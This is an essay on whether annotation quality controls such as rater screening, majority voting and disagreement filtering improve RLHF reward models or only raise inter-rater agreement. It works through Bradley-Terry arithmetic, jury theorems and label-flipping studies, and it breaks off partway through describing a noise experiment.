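# Do annotation quality controls improve reward models, or only raise agreement between raters?

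## Preference labels, quality controls and the question about them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their outputs. A rater reads a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. The prompt, the responses and the mark make up a preference pair, and developers collect tens or hundreds of thousands of these. A reward model learns from the pairs to give each response a single score, with higher scores for responses it predicts people would prefer. The developer then uses the scores to train the policy, the language model that people will talk to.

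Raters make mistakes and differ in taste, so developers screen them, ask several people to label the same pair, and discard labels that don't fit with the rest. These quality controls reliably raise agreement between raters, but higher agreement doesn't show that they also produce a more accurate reward model or a better-behaved policy.

### From preference pairs to a policy

The usual reward model rests on a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the model gives response A the score r_A and response B the score r_B, then

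P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The predicted preference probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, called the reward margin. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred, and adding ten points to both scores leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Training adjusts the scores so that the formula gives the raters' choices a high probability. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) gives the loss for one pair as log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)), the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the margin is 1 and the model gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. The loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B, and the correction to the margin is 2.7 times as strong in the second case. Labels that contradict the model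 change it most, which is a good reason to worry about wrong labels.

But a dissenting label, mistaken or not, affects how far apart the model places the two responses. If four people judge the pair and three choose A, the average loss is lowest when the model gives A a 75% chance of being chosen, a margin of about 1.1. Without the fourth person's label, the loss keeps falling however large the margin grows.

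Developers can also collect rankings and split them into pairs. For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, raters ranked four to nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

The simplest use of a finished reward model is best-of-N: generate N responses and keep the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the policy itself. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score, so that the policy was in effect maximising

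r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy, π_ref the model it started from and β the strength of the penalty. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used the same device in an earlier OpenAI project, partly to keep the policy from drifting towards text unlike anything the reward model had met in training. Out there the scores are unreliable, and training would push the policy towards whatever happened to score well.

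Direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, does without the separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the derivation. For any reward, the policy that does best under the penalty has a known form: π_ref(y|x) times e^(r(x, y)/β), divided by a constant Z(x) that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

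r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. The difference goes into the Bradley-Terry formula, and under DPO the same loss now trains the policy directly on each label, without a separate reward model. With β at 0.1, a policy that has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one has a margin of only 0.14. That margin gives the chosen response a 53% chance of being preferred, so training continues to widen it.

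### The controls

Developers choose from a fairly standard list:

- Rater screening: candidates label a trial batch, and the developer hires those who do well, which often means those whose choices match the researchers' own.
- Clearer guidelines: researchers rewrite the instructions when raters' questions expose a case that the old wording left open.
- Several labels per item: two or more people judge the same pair independently.
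- Majority vote: the choice that most of them made becomes the pair's label.
- Removal of outlying labels: the developer drops a rating that lies far from the others on the same item.
- Removal of raters who disagree with others: all the work of a person who often departs from the rest goes.
- Removal of contested items: the developer discards the whole pair when raters split on it.
- Review: a second person checks finished labels and corrects or deletes the bad ones.

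Removing labels, raters or items because they disagree with others is disagreement filtering, and most of the dispute is about that.

Teams used different controls from the start. Ouyang and colleagues compared each candidate's rankings with their own and set a soft cutoff at 75% agreement. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a public dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, built with nearly every control on the list. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic did not filter workers on agreement. They spot-checked how well workers wrote, guessing that people who held interesting conversations with the model would also judge its responses well. They hoped that diverse data would be about as useful for the effort as a smaller set with heavier checking. They did apply one filter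 to items, leaving out every comparison in which the worker had expressed only the weakest available preference.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. Some of that would happen if both were tossing coins, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Take two raters who each judge the same 100 pairs.

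| | Second rater picks A | Second rater picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater picks A | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| First rater picks B | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 30 = 75 pairs, so raw agreement is 75%. If their choices were unrelated, both would pick A on 0.60 × 0.55 = 33% of pairs and both would pick B on 0.40 × 0.45 = 18%, so chance agreement is 51%. Kappa is (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or 0.49. The correction matters most when one answer dominates. Two raters who each mark 90% of responses "harmless" at random will agree 82% of the time, with a kappa of zero. For graded ratings, Wang and colleagues used a weighted version of kappa, which counts a gap between 0 and 4 much more heavily than a gap between 0 and 1.

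The published agreement rates that people still cite are old. In OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project, labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time on the training data. For InstructGPT in 2022, the figure was 72.6%, plus or minus 1.5 points. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues called poor. If each side of a pair wins about half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and these rates correspond to kappas of roughly 0.45 for OpenAI's labellers and 0.26 for Anthropic's comparison. Later practice is harder to determine. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, describes how OpenAI chose its InstructGPT raters but finds no further information for GPT-4 or later work.

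The two companies' agreement rates measure different things, so the gap between them does not show a difference in rater quality. Anthropic's figure compares researchers with crowdworkers, while OpenAI's compares labellers with one another, and the items differed too. The choice of items alone can change the rate considerably. Stiennon and colleagues found that their own researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, between two summaries from the same policy, and about 80% on the easiest. On comparisons they had discussed, they agreed about 95% of the time.

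To see whether InstructGPT pleased people outside the training team, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of raters from the same vendors without a screening test. These raters agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, more often than the screened raters did. This was not a controlled test of screening, but it gives little reason to think that screening produced the agreement among the screened raters.

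### Two claims about what the controls do

The case for quality controls starts from the fact that some labels are wrong. Raters tire, misread the prompt or miss a factual mistake, and each wrong label pushes the reward model's scores in the wrong direction. Careless raters tend to disagree with their colleagues, so disagreement is an easy way to find errors. Wang and colleagues report that agreement was crucial for training in their early explorations, since noisy labels can make it harder for the model to learn what earns a high score. Other evidence goes beyond agreement between raters. When Stiennon and colleagues replaced a single label with the majority choice of three labellers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. The researchers had defined the task as matching their own judgement of a good summary, so by that definition the labels became more correct.

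The opposing claim is that controls select people and items that already agree, and so mainly improve the agreement statistic. Gooding and Mansoor (2023) argue in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that agreement depends heavily on the difference in quality between two responses. They show two comparisons from the OpenAI summarisation data, one with 22 votes split 11 to 11 and one with 22 unanimous votes. Discarding the split comparison raises agreement even if no rater made a mistake. A dataset built this way fills up with easy contrasts, from which a model can learn only superficial lessons. Filtering on disagreement also misses errors that most raters share, and it may delete dissenting labels that record a different preference.

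Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept part of each claim. They argue that some labels reflect no preference, because people will answer a question even when they have no view on it, but that disagreement with other people is a poor test for such labels. They propose checking raters against themselves, for instance by asking the same question again in a later session, and excluding or downweighting unstable answers.

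The two main claims are compatible up to a point. Some disagreement is random label error, meaning mistakes unrelated to the content of the pair, and removing those mistakes should help if enough data remains. How much it helps depends on how much of the disagreement is random error rather than close calls or differences in taste. The effect of quality controls also depends on how much damage comes from systematic label error, where raters lean the same wrong way, such as towards longer or more flattering responses. Agreement statistics cannot separate these causes because they all affect the same number.

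### Four outcomes

Studies of quality controls measure four different things, and a gain in one of them need not carry over to the next.

Agreement is the easiest to measure because it requires only the labels. Checking whether labels are correct also requires a standard from outside the group of raters, such as a program's test results, a verified fact or an expert's verdict. There may be no such standard for some judgments, like which of two poems is better.

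Reward model accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the response labeled as better. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the unseen group and 72.4% on raters whose labels were used in training. These figures are hard to interpret because the test labels also contain disagreement. Lambert and colleagues put the resulting ceiling on accuracy at 60% to 70% for several older test sets. A developer can therefore raise measured accuracy by filtering the test set, without changing the reward model.

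A reward model can also be better than the labels it was trained on. On about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's largest preference model (its name for a reward model) agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it was trained to predict the crowdworkers' choices. Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was poor, but the result makes sense because random labeling errors partly cancel out over many thousands of pairs.

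Researchers measure policy behaviour, which is what users experience, by having people compare outputs or by counting particular faults. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of its predecessor, GPT-3, 85% of the time. On tasks that should draw only on the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These results are strong evidence for training on preferences, but they don't show whether screening raters helps, because the unscreened raters produced no training data and there was no second policy to compare.

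### RewardBench

Researchers need a common test with reliable answers to compare reward models trained on different data. RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, became the most widely used test. Its core has 2,985 prompts, each with one better and one worse response. A reward model gets an item right if it scores the better response higher, so random guessing gets about 50% right.

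Most of the items come from existing evaluation sets, and the curators looked for pairs with a definite reason to prefer one response. The reasoning section (1,431 items) pairs working code with buggy code, and reference solutions to mathematics problems with a model's wrong ones. In the safety section (740), the preferred response refuses dangerous requests but answers harmless ones that sound alarming. The chat section (358) mostly pairs a strong model's response with a weaker model's. Chat Hard (456) contains pairs that are close in quality and pairs with a misleading response, such as a fluent answer to a slightly different question.

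People then checked the pairs by hand. They removed pairs in which both responses were wrong, or in which the supposedly better one was wrong or ignored clear formatting instructions. They removed about 10% of the responses in the items from MT-Bench, a chatbot test whose ratings had come from GPT-4. This quality control differs from disagreement filtering because it removes pairs for faults in the responses, even if raters agree. The curators' instructions forbade skipping a pair because the choice was hard, on the ground that this would make the test artificially easy.

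This selection still limits what RewardBench can measure, because the benchmark mainly covers questions where someone can show that one response is better. About a third of it is code. The leading open model in the 2024 paper scored 97.3% on reasoning but 74.3% on a separate collection of older preference test sets, which the curators gave half weight in the overall score, partly because of noise. Filtering every contested matter of taste out of the training data might not lower a reward model's score on the core items.

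*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts. In most sections, the reward model must pick the one right response out of four, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. Models score about 20 points lower on average than on the original. The factuality section uses agreement to filter the test data, and a response received a label only if two language models, judging separately, reached the same verdict on its accuracy. In the safety section, the designers deliberately stayed cautious where users might disagree about what a model should do. Both benchmarks are good at detecting when a reward model prefers a wrong answer to a right one, but much weaker at evaluating it on pairs over which reasonable people disagree.

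## How measured agreement can rise without more accurate labels

Suppose one response in every preference pair is better, so each label is either right or wrong. This assumption favors quality controls, because in real data a dissenting label may reflect an honest difference in taste. Even so, a filter can raise agreement from chance level to 100% without making the labels more accurate. Simple arithmetic is enough to work out when this happens and when filtering does improve accuracy.

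### Keeping the three closest votes

Suppose five raters each vote for A or B on every pair, and the developer keeps the three votes closest to one another. With only two options, at least three of the five votes must match, so the kept votes are unanimous on every pair, whoever the raters are. Wang and colleagues did something similar for HelpSteer2, though with graded ratings instead of votes for A or B.

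Suppose raters choose between A and B by flipping coins, and the developer then keeps only the votes that match. Any two raters agree on 50% of pairs before this filter and on 100% after it, and Cohen's kappa rises from 0 to 1, but the labels are right 50% of the time throughout. Kappa's correction for chance does not prevent this because it adjusts only for how often each rater picks A or B, not for the developer's selection of matching votes.

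Now suppose that each rater is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right (49% of pairs) or both are wrong (9%), which makes 58%. The filter raises that to 100%, and the kept label is right whenever at least three of the five raters were right:

0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.168 + 0.360 + 0.309 = 0.837

In this example, 83.7% of the labels are right, compared with 70% for a single rater. The improvement comes from collecting five votes. Dropping two of them changes no label, because the three kept votes always match the choice of an ordinary majority vote of all five.

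Dropping them also loses information. The label is right 98.6% of the time when all five raters agreed, but only 70% of the time when they split three to two. After the filter, both kinds of pair show three matching votes, so nobody can tell them apart.

### Discarding the pairs on which raters split

Disagreement filtering can make labels more accurate when it removes whole pairs. If three independent raters are each right 70% of the time, all three are right on 34.3% of pairs (0.7³) and all three are wrong on 2.7% (0.3³). A developer who keeps only the pairs on which all three agree keeps 37% of the pairs, and 92.7% of their labels are right (34.3/37). A majority vote of the three raters over all the pairs would be right 78.4% of the time.

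The price is the other 63% of the data. On those pairs the vote was two to one, and the majority's label is right 70% of the time, exactly as often as one rater's label. (One of the two matching votes cancels the opposing vote, which leaves the evidence of a single vote.) A developer who collects one label per pair trains on nothing better than that. With a budget of 3,000 labels, the choices look like this:

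| Use of 3,000 labels | Pairs | Right labels | Wrong labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One label per pair | 3,000 | 2,100 | 900 | 70% |
| Three per pair, majority vote | 1,000 | 784 | 216 | 78.4% |
| Three per pair, unanimous pairs only | 370 | 343 | 27 | 92.7% |

We can't tell from the table which row would train the best reward model, because that depends on how much the model gains from cleaner labels and how much from more pairs. Every pair in the example is also equally hard, whereas in practice the pairs that are kept will tend to be the easy ones, as Gooding and Mansoor objected.

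### A bias that raters share

Suppose next that 20% of pairs mislead the raters, for example because the worse response is longer or more flattering. Each rater is right only 10% of the time on these pairs and 80% of the time on the rest. The raters still err independently within each group. The developer again collects three votes per pair and requires unanimity.

| | Majority vote, all pairs | Unanimous pairs only |
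|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs kept | 100% | 56% |
| Agreement between two raters | 71% | 100% |
| Labels that are right | 72.2% | 72.9% |
| Misleading pairs, as a share of the data | 20% | 26% |
| Wrong labels on ordinary pairs, as a share of the data | 8.3% | 1.1% |
| Wrong labels on misleading pairs, as a share of the data | 19.4% | 25.9% |

Filtering raises agreement by 29 points but accuracy by less than one. The filter keeps only the pairs on which all three raters agree. Each rater is wrong 90% of the time on misleading pairs and right 80% of the time on ordinary ones, so the filter keeps 73% of the misleading pairs (0.9³ + 0.1³) but only 52% of the ordinary ones (0.8³ + 0.2³).

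The filter changes the mix of errors much more than the total. Misleading pairs account for 70% of the wrong labels under majority voting and 96% after the filter. The filter has removed nearly all the random error, which would partly have cancelled out in training, and has concentrated the systematic error. A reward model trained on the filtered pairs could plausibly favor length or flattery more strongly than one trained on all of them, even though its labels are slightly more accurate.

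A stricter filter makes the labels less accurate. If the developer collects five votes and requires all five to match, only 68.9% of the labels are right, and misleading pairs make up 31% of the data. A majority vote of the same five raters gets 75.5% right. If the developer requires ten raters to all agree, accuracy falls to 55%.

### Condorcet's condition

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern version of his result. If voters are right or wrong independently of one another, and each has the same chance, above one half, of being right, then the majority is more likely to be right the more voters there are (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties). The probability of a correct majority approaches 1 as the group grows.

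Both conditions matter for raters. When each rater is right less than half the time, extra votes make the majority worse. On the misleading pairs above, a majority of three is right 2.8% of the time and a majority of five 0.9%. Independence is hard to secure because anything that influences several raters at once correlates their votes, even if they never speak to each other. The encyclopedia's examples are shared evidence, shared concepts and distractions such as noise or heat. Raters on a labelling project read the same guidelines and the same fluent wrong answer, and they usually have the same few minutes to check it.

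In the example with misleading pairs, the votes are independent once we know which kind of pair the raters are looking at. They aren't independent when we pool the two kinds, because one rater's error makes it more likely that the pair is misleading and that the next rater will err too. A newer jury theorem covers this situation. It requires only that voters be competent more often than not, in a sense it defines exactly, and it reaches a weaker conclusion. More voters still help, but the majority's accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the evidence favors the right answer, plus half of those on which it favors neither. With many raters, the majority is nearly always right on ordinary pairs and nearly always wrong on misleading ones, so the ceiling here is 80%.

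Jury theorems also assume a correct answer that exists before anyone votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that judgments of taste may not have one. When the choice between two responses depends on taste, a majority vote shows the developer at most which response more people like.

### Agreement before and after a filter

After raters' disagreements are filtered out, the agreement rate mostly reflects the filter rather than the raters, so a rise in agreement across that step should not be read as a rise in quality. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports that kappa rose from 0.489 to 0.843 once the team kept only the three most similar ratings and dropped pairs with widely split ratings. Some of that rise would have appeared even if the raters had been careless.

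A fairer comparison would send the surviving pairs to new raters and keep every vote they cast. New raters who flip coins would agree 50% of the time. New raters who are right 70% of the time would agree 58% of the time, as the old ones did before the filter. In the example with misleading pairs, the new raters would agree on 72% of the surviving pairs, one percentage point more than on the full set. This test removes the perfect agreement created by the filter, but it can't detect a shared bias, because the same pairs would mislead the new raters.

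### Reliability and validity

Researchers who code texts by hand have long distinguished reliability, which means that repeating a measurement gives the same result, from validity, which means that it captures what it is supposed to capture. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, treat reliability as a precondition for showing validity, because coders who contradict each other cannot all be right unless the categories don't fit the material. But they add that agreement cannot ensure validity, since two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong. James (2026) is less careful in a recent guide, *Counting on Consensus*, writing that the consistency of human judgments determines the validity of datasets, which the example with misleading pairs refutes.

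*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) argues that high agreement is neither sufficient nor necessary for good labels. Two raters who always give the wrong answer agree perfectly. Accurate raters can have a low kappa when nearly everything belongs in one category. If 95% of responses are harmless, two independent raters who each classify 90% of responses correctly have a kappa of about 0.25. Raters who agree with each other on only 58% of pairs can still produce a majority label that is right 95% of the time when fifteen of them vote. It is therefore reasonable to require high agreement when a dataset has one label per pair, but much less so when it pools many labels per pair.

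Developers can also raise agreement by narrowing the question they ask raters. Telling raters always to choose the longer response would bring agreement close to 100%, but the labels would then measure length. Real guidelines narrow the question less, and often sensibly. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), a benchmark of models that read images, reports that three expert raters were at first unanimous about a response's correctness 61% of the time. Some raters had been flagging doubtful points, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil when the picture didn't show which. Unanimity rose to 75% after the researchers told raters to look for omissions as well as errors, but to count only major ones and concentrate on what was objectively wrong.

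Part of that gain may well come from better judgement, because raters who know what to look for miss less. But the meaning of the label also changed, from whether the response is correct to whether it contains a major, objective fault. The new meaning suits a benchmark that needs defensible answers, but it suits a reward model less well if users care about the small or debatable faults that the raters have learned to pass over. Training raters to match one standard, or hiring those who already match the researchers, likewise makes the labels a more consistent record of that standard, but makes them more accurate only to the extent that the standard is right.

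*Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement* (Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues, 2023) rejects the assumption that every text has one correct classification. A text may give too little information to settle its meaning, it may support several meanings at once, or the categories may offer more than one acceptable way to record the same meaning. If independent coders consistently disagree about such a text, their disagreement tells the researcher something true about it. Baden and colleagues write that forcing those coders to agree risks "buying reliability at the cost of validity." They study media texts, but raters face much the same problem when a prompt doesn't say whether the user wants a short answer or a thorough one.

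### Estimating each rater's errors

Instead of counting matches, statisticians can estimate how accurate each rater is. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) describes a method for patient records, where several doctors may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. The method starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority's choice, and uses it to estimate how often each doctor makes each kind of mistake. It then recalculates the answers, using these error rates to weight each doctor's answers, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

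The result can overrule the majority. Passonneau and Carpenter work through a case with two categories, where 20% of items belong in category 1 and 80% in category 2. Two raters choose category 1 and a third chooses category 2. The first two are poor at recognising category 2, which they mistake for category 1 on 40% and 30% of occasions. The third gets it right 80% of the time, and wrongly assigns a category 1 item to it only 10% of the time. The method multiplies each category's frequency by the probability of these three votes:

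Category 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

Category 2: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The item has an 89% probability of belonging in category 2. A developer who deleted the third vote as an outlier would lose the most informative of the three labels. The same calculation on the remaining two gives almost exactly even odds.

The method can also use votes from a rater who often disagrees with colleagues, provided the rater's errors follow a pattern it can learn. It fails when raters share a bias, because it assumes that their errors are independent given the true answer. With the votes from the example with misleading pairs, and with A and B correct equally often, it would estimate that each rater is right 82% of the time, when the true figure is 66%. It would also fit the votes perfectly, so the data would not reveal the error.

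### More labels per pair or more pairs

Repeated labels cost money that could buy new pairs. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, compared the two uses on twelve standard classification datasets. They replaced the true labels with noisy ones that were right with a fixed probability, trained decision trees on them and tested the trees against the true labels. On a mushroom dataset with labels that were right 60% of the time, relabelling the same 100 examples worked better than adding new ones. When labels were right 80% of the time and the starting set had only 50 examples, adding new ones worked better, because repeated labelling soon corrected about as many errors as it could in those 50 and there was little more to learn from them.

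The relative cost of examples and labels also matters. Sheng and colleagues found that when a new example cost three times as much as a label, and labels were right 60% of the time, five votes per example beat single labels on eleven of twelve datasets and tied on the other. In that setting, training on the split votes as weighted examples also did at least as well as training on the majority label, and usually better. The advantage disappeared when labels were right 80% of the time.

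A language model writes both responses in a preference pair, so most of the cost is the rater's time. For that situation, *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) recommends labelling many examples once, provided raters are good enough. In *ActiveLab* (2023), which used simulated raters and far more unlabelled data than the budget could cover, relabelling appeared vital once more than 20% of labels were wrong. OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other about 72% of the time. If independent errors caused all their disagreement, about 17% of each labeller's labels were wrong. That is too close to the 20% threshold to recommend either single labelling or relabelling with much confidence, especially as the threshold comes from a small robot-navigation dataset rather than language data.

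The mix of raters also affects how accurate the majority label is. By the formula Sheng and colleagues give for three raters of unequal skill, raters who are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time reach a majority accuracy of 78.8%, slightly below the best rater's 80%. This supports screening raters for accuracy on questions with known answers, which is different from removing those who disagree with the rest.

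Developers who relabel some of their data usually have an obvious rule for choosing which pairs to check again, which is to pick those on which raters disagree. For HelpSteer2, the developers added two more raters only when the first three differed widely. Sheng and colleagues tested a version of this rule and found that it did well at first but eventually improved the labels less than giving every example the same number of votes. It used most of the new labels on a small set of examples and never rechecked those whose votes were unanimous but wrong. A better rule combined uncertainty about the votes with the uncertainty of a model trained on the data, and raised average accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% with labels that were right 60% of the time. The model helps because it can flag a unanimous label that doesn't fit the pattern of the other examples. But if the unanimous mistakes follow their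 own pattern, the model will learn it and stop flagging them.

All these experiments generated errors independently, but Sheng and colleagues expected real raters' errors to be correlated. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) still assumes independence when it treats asking one expert several times as equivalent to asking a pool of people. That holds for lapses of attention, which the expert may correct on a second look. But an expert who misunderstands the question is likely to give the same wrong answer every time, producing perfect agreement.

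## Experiments that flip preference labels on purpose

Quality controls are worth paying for only if wrong labels damage the models trained on them. Researchers test this by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in some pairs, training a model on the altered data and comparing it with one trained on the original labels. If flipping 20% of the labels hardly changes the model, a control that removes errors of that kind would bring little benefit.

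The answer depends on which labels the experimenter flips, and some algebra shows what to expect before anyone trains a model.

### Random flips shrink the margin

Suppose people prefer response A to response B with probability P, and an experimenter then flips each label with probability e, whatever the pair contains. A label in the new data favors A if it was a vote for A that escaped the flip or a vote for B that didn't. The observed preference for A is therefore

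P′ = (1 − e)P + e(1 − P) = e + (1 − 2e)P

If raters prefer one response with probability P = 0.9 and a fraction e = 0.2 of labels are flipped at random, the observed preference P′ is 0.74. The Bradley-Terry margin is the log-odds of the preference, ln[P/(1 − P)], so it falls from 2.20 to 1.05. But as long as e is below 50%, P′ is above one half whenever P is, so a reward model with enough data still ranks the better response first. At 50% every pair looks like a tie, and above 50% the order reverses.

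Flipping labels shrinks large margins more than small ones. At a flip rate of 20%, a near-tie keeps 60% of its margin, while a pair on which 99% of people agree keeps only 29%. Even a unanimous preference can't produce a margin above 1.39, because a fifth of the labels contradict it. If every margin shrank by the same factor, the order would be unaffected, and a developer using reinforcement learning could compensate by lowering the penalty β in proportion. But flips disproportionately narrow the gap between a slightly better response and a much better one, and changing β can't correct that.

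Accuracy depends only on which response the reward model scores higher, so random flips lower it mainly by making the data less informative. When raters are almost evenly split on a pair, flipping a fraction e of the labels multiplies the preference's distance from 50% by 1 − 2e, while the random variation in the labels stays about the same. The number of labels needed to detect the preference therefore grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)².

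| Flip rate | Observed preference when P = 0.9 | Margin | Labels that do the work of one clean label on a close pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 1 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 25 |
| 45% | 54% | 0.16 | 100 |

Flipping the first 10% of labels multiplies the number of labels needed by 1.6, while going from 30% to 40% flipped quadruples it. A large dataset can compensate for the first increase much more easily than the second.

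### Systematic errors add something of their own

Now suppose raters lean towards longer responses. The observed log-odds become

(r_A − r_B) + b(f_A − f_B)

where f measures the feature, here length, and b is the strength of the bias. Say A is better by 0.4, so that unbiased raters would choose it 60% of the time, but B is longer and its extra length is worth 0.8 to these raters. The log-odds are then −0.4, and A wins only 40% of the votes. Collecting more labels will only measure that 40% more precisely.

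The Bradley-Terry loss does not reveal the bias, because a reward model that adds b × f to every score fits the biased labels perfectly. *ABC-Align* (2026) simulates this kind of bias by defining the true reward as a weighted sum of 20 features and creating a biased teacher by adding a fixed direction to the weights. Larger additions make more of the teacher's labels wrong.

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) apply similar reasoning to raters under sustained stress. If stress pushes preferences in one direction for long enough, averaging over many labels will not remove the shift. They present this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, so whether stress shifts preference labels in practice is still open.

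Some errors fall between these two cases because their rate depends on the pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives each pair its own flip rate and applies the formula for random flips to each pair separately, so the 50% threshold also applies to each pair. An overall flip rate of 20% can come from a rate of 20% on every pair, which leaves every preference in the right order, or from a rate of 80% on a quarter of the pairs and zero on the rest, which reverses the preferences in that quarter. If the model can recognise those pairs from their text, it will learn the reversed preferences.

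### Accuracy holds up while confidence falls

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels at random in four public datasets, then trained reward models from four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless comparisons, UltraFeedback has labels from an AI model, LMSYS has votes from users of a chatbot comparison site, and SafeRLHF focuses on safety. The percentages below show how much of its peak accuracy each reward model kept when they flipped 30% of the training labels.

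| Starting model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

Shen and colleagues describe performance as unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels are flipped, and they saw the same pattern on RewardBench. That description is too generous for some of these numbers, because guessing already gets 50% right. Suppose a reward model scored 70% with the original labels. It would still have most of its advantage over guessing if it kept 95% of that accuracy and scored 66.5%, but only about a quarter of the advantage if it kept 79% and scored about 55%.

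Still, most of the models held up well, and redundancy in the data probably helped. In the same study, reward models trained on 10% to 25% of HH-RLHF reached 95% of the accuracy they got from the full dataset. By the arithmetic above, labels on close pairs with 30% flips carry about as much information as 16% as many clean labels, so a dataset this redundant can lose a lot of information before accuracy falls much. Model size doesn't explain which models held up. The plain 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 lost the most accuracy on HH-RLHF and SafeRLHF, while the chat version of the same model lost much less.

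The models' confidence changed far more than their accuracy. As the flip rate rose, the predicted probability that the better response would win clustered around 50%, as the formula implies. This happened fastest for HH-RLHF and LMSYS, and Shen and colleagues suggest that the HH-RLHF labels may have been noisier to begin with.

The drop in confidence was partly an improvement. Calibration error, the gap between a model's predicted probabilities and how often it is right, fell from 0.183 to 0.086 for UltraFeedback when 30% of the labels were flipped. But a model that predicts 50% for every comparison has no calibration error when half the outcomes go each way, and it is useless for choosing between responses.

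A later experiment with DPO suggests the same. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), accuracy on clean preferences fell only slightly as the share of randomly flipped labels rose to 30%, although the loss being tested was designed to correct for flips.

### Policies trained on noisy preferences

A reward model that keeps its accuracy might still train a worse policy. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured the policy directly in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They first trained a reward model with 11 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. This gold reward model gives a known right answer for every pair, which human labels can't do.

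A smaller model, with 770 million parameters, then wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the team grouped them into four pairs. Simulated raters labelled the pairs with error rates from 5% to 50%, and the team used DPO to train the smaller model on the labels. They then measured the trained model's win rate, which is how often the gold reward model scored its response above one from the same model before DPO. The team did this for summaries of Reddit posts and for helpful dialogue, and repeated each experiment five to ten times.

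The simulated raters made three kinds of error:

- Random noise: every pair has the same chance of a wrong label.
- Stochastic noise: the rater chooses the better response with probability sigmoid(gap/γ), where the gap is the difference in gold scores. Errors are common on close pairs and rare on clear ones, and raising γ produces more of them.
- Gaussian noise: the rater adds a random amount from a bell curve to each gold score before comparing them, like an imprecise reward model.

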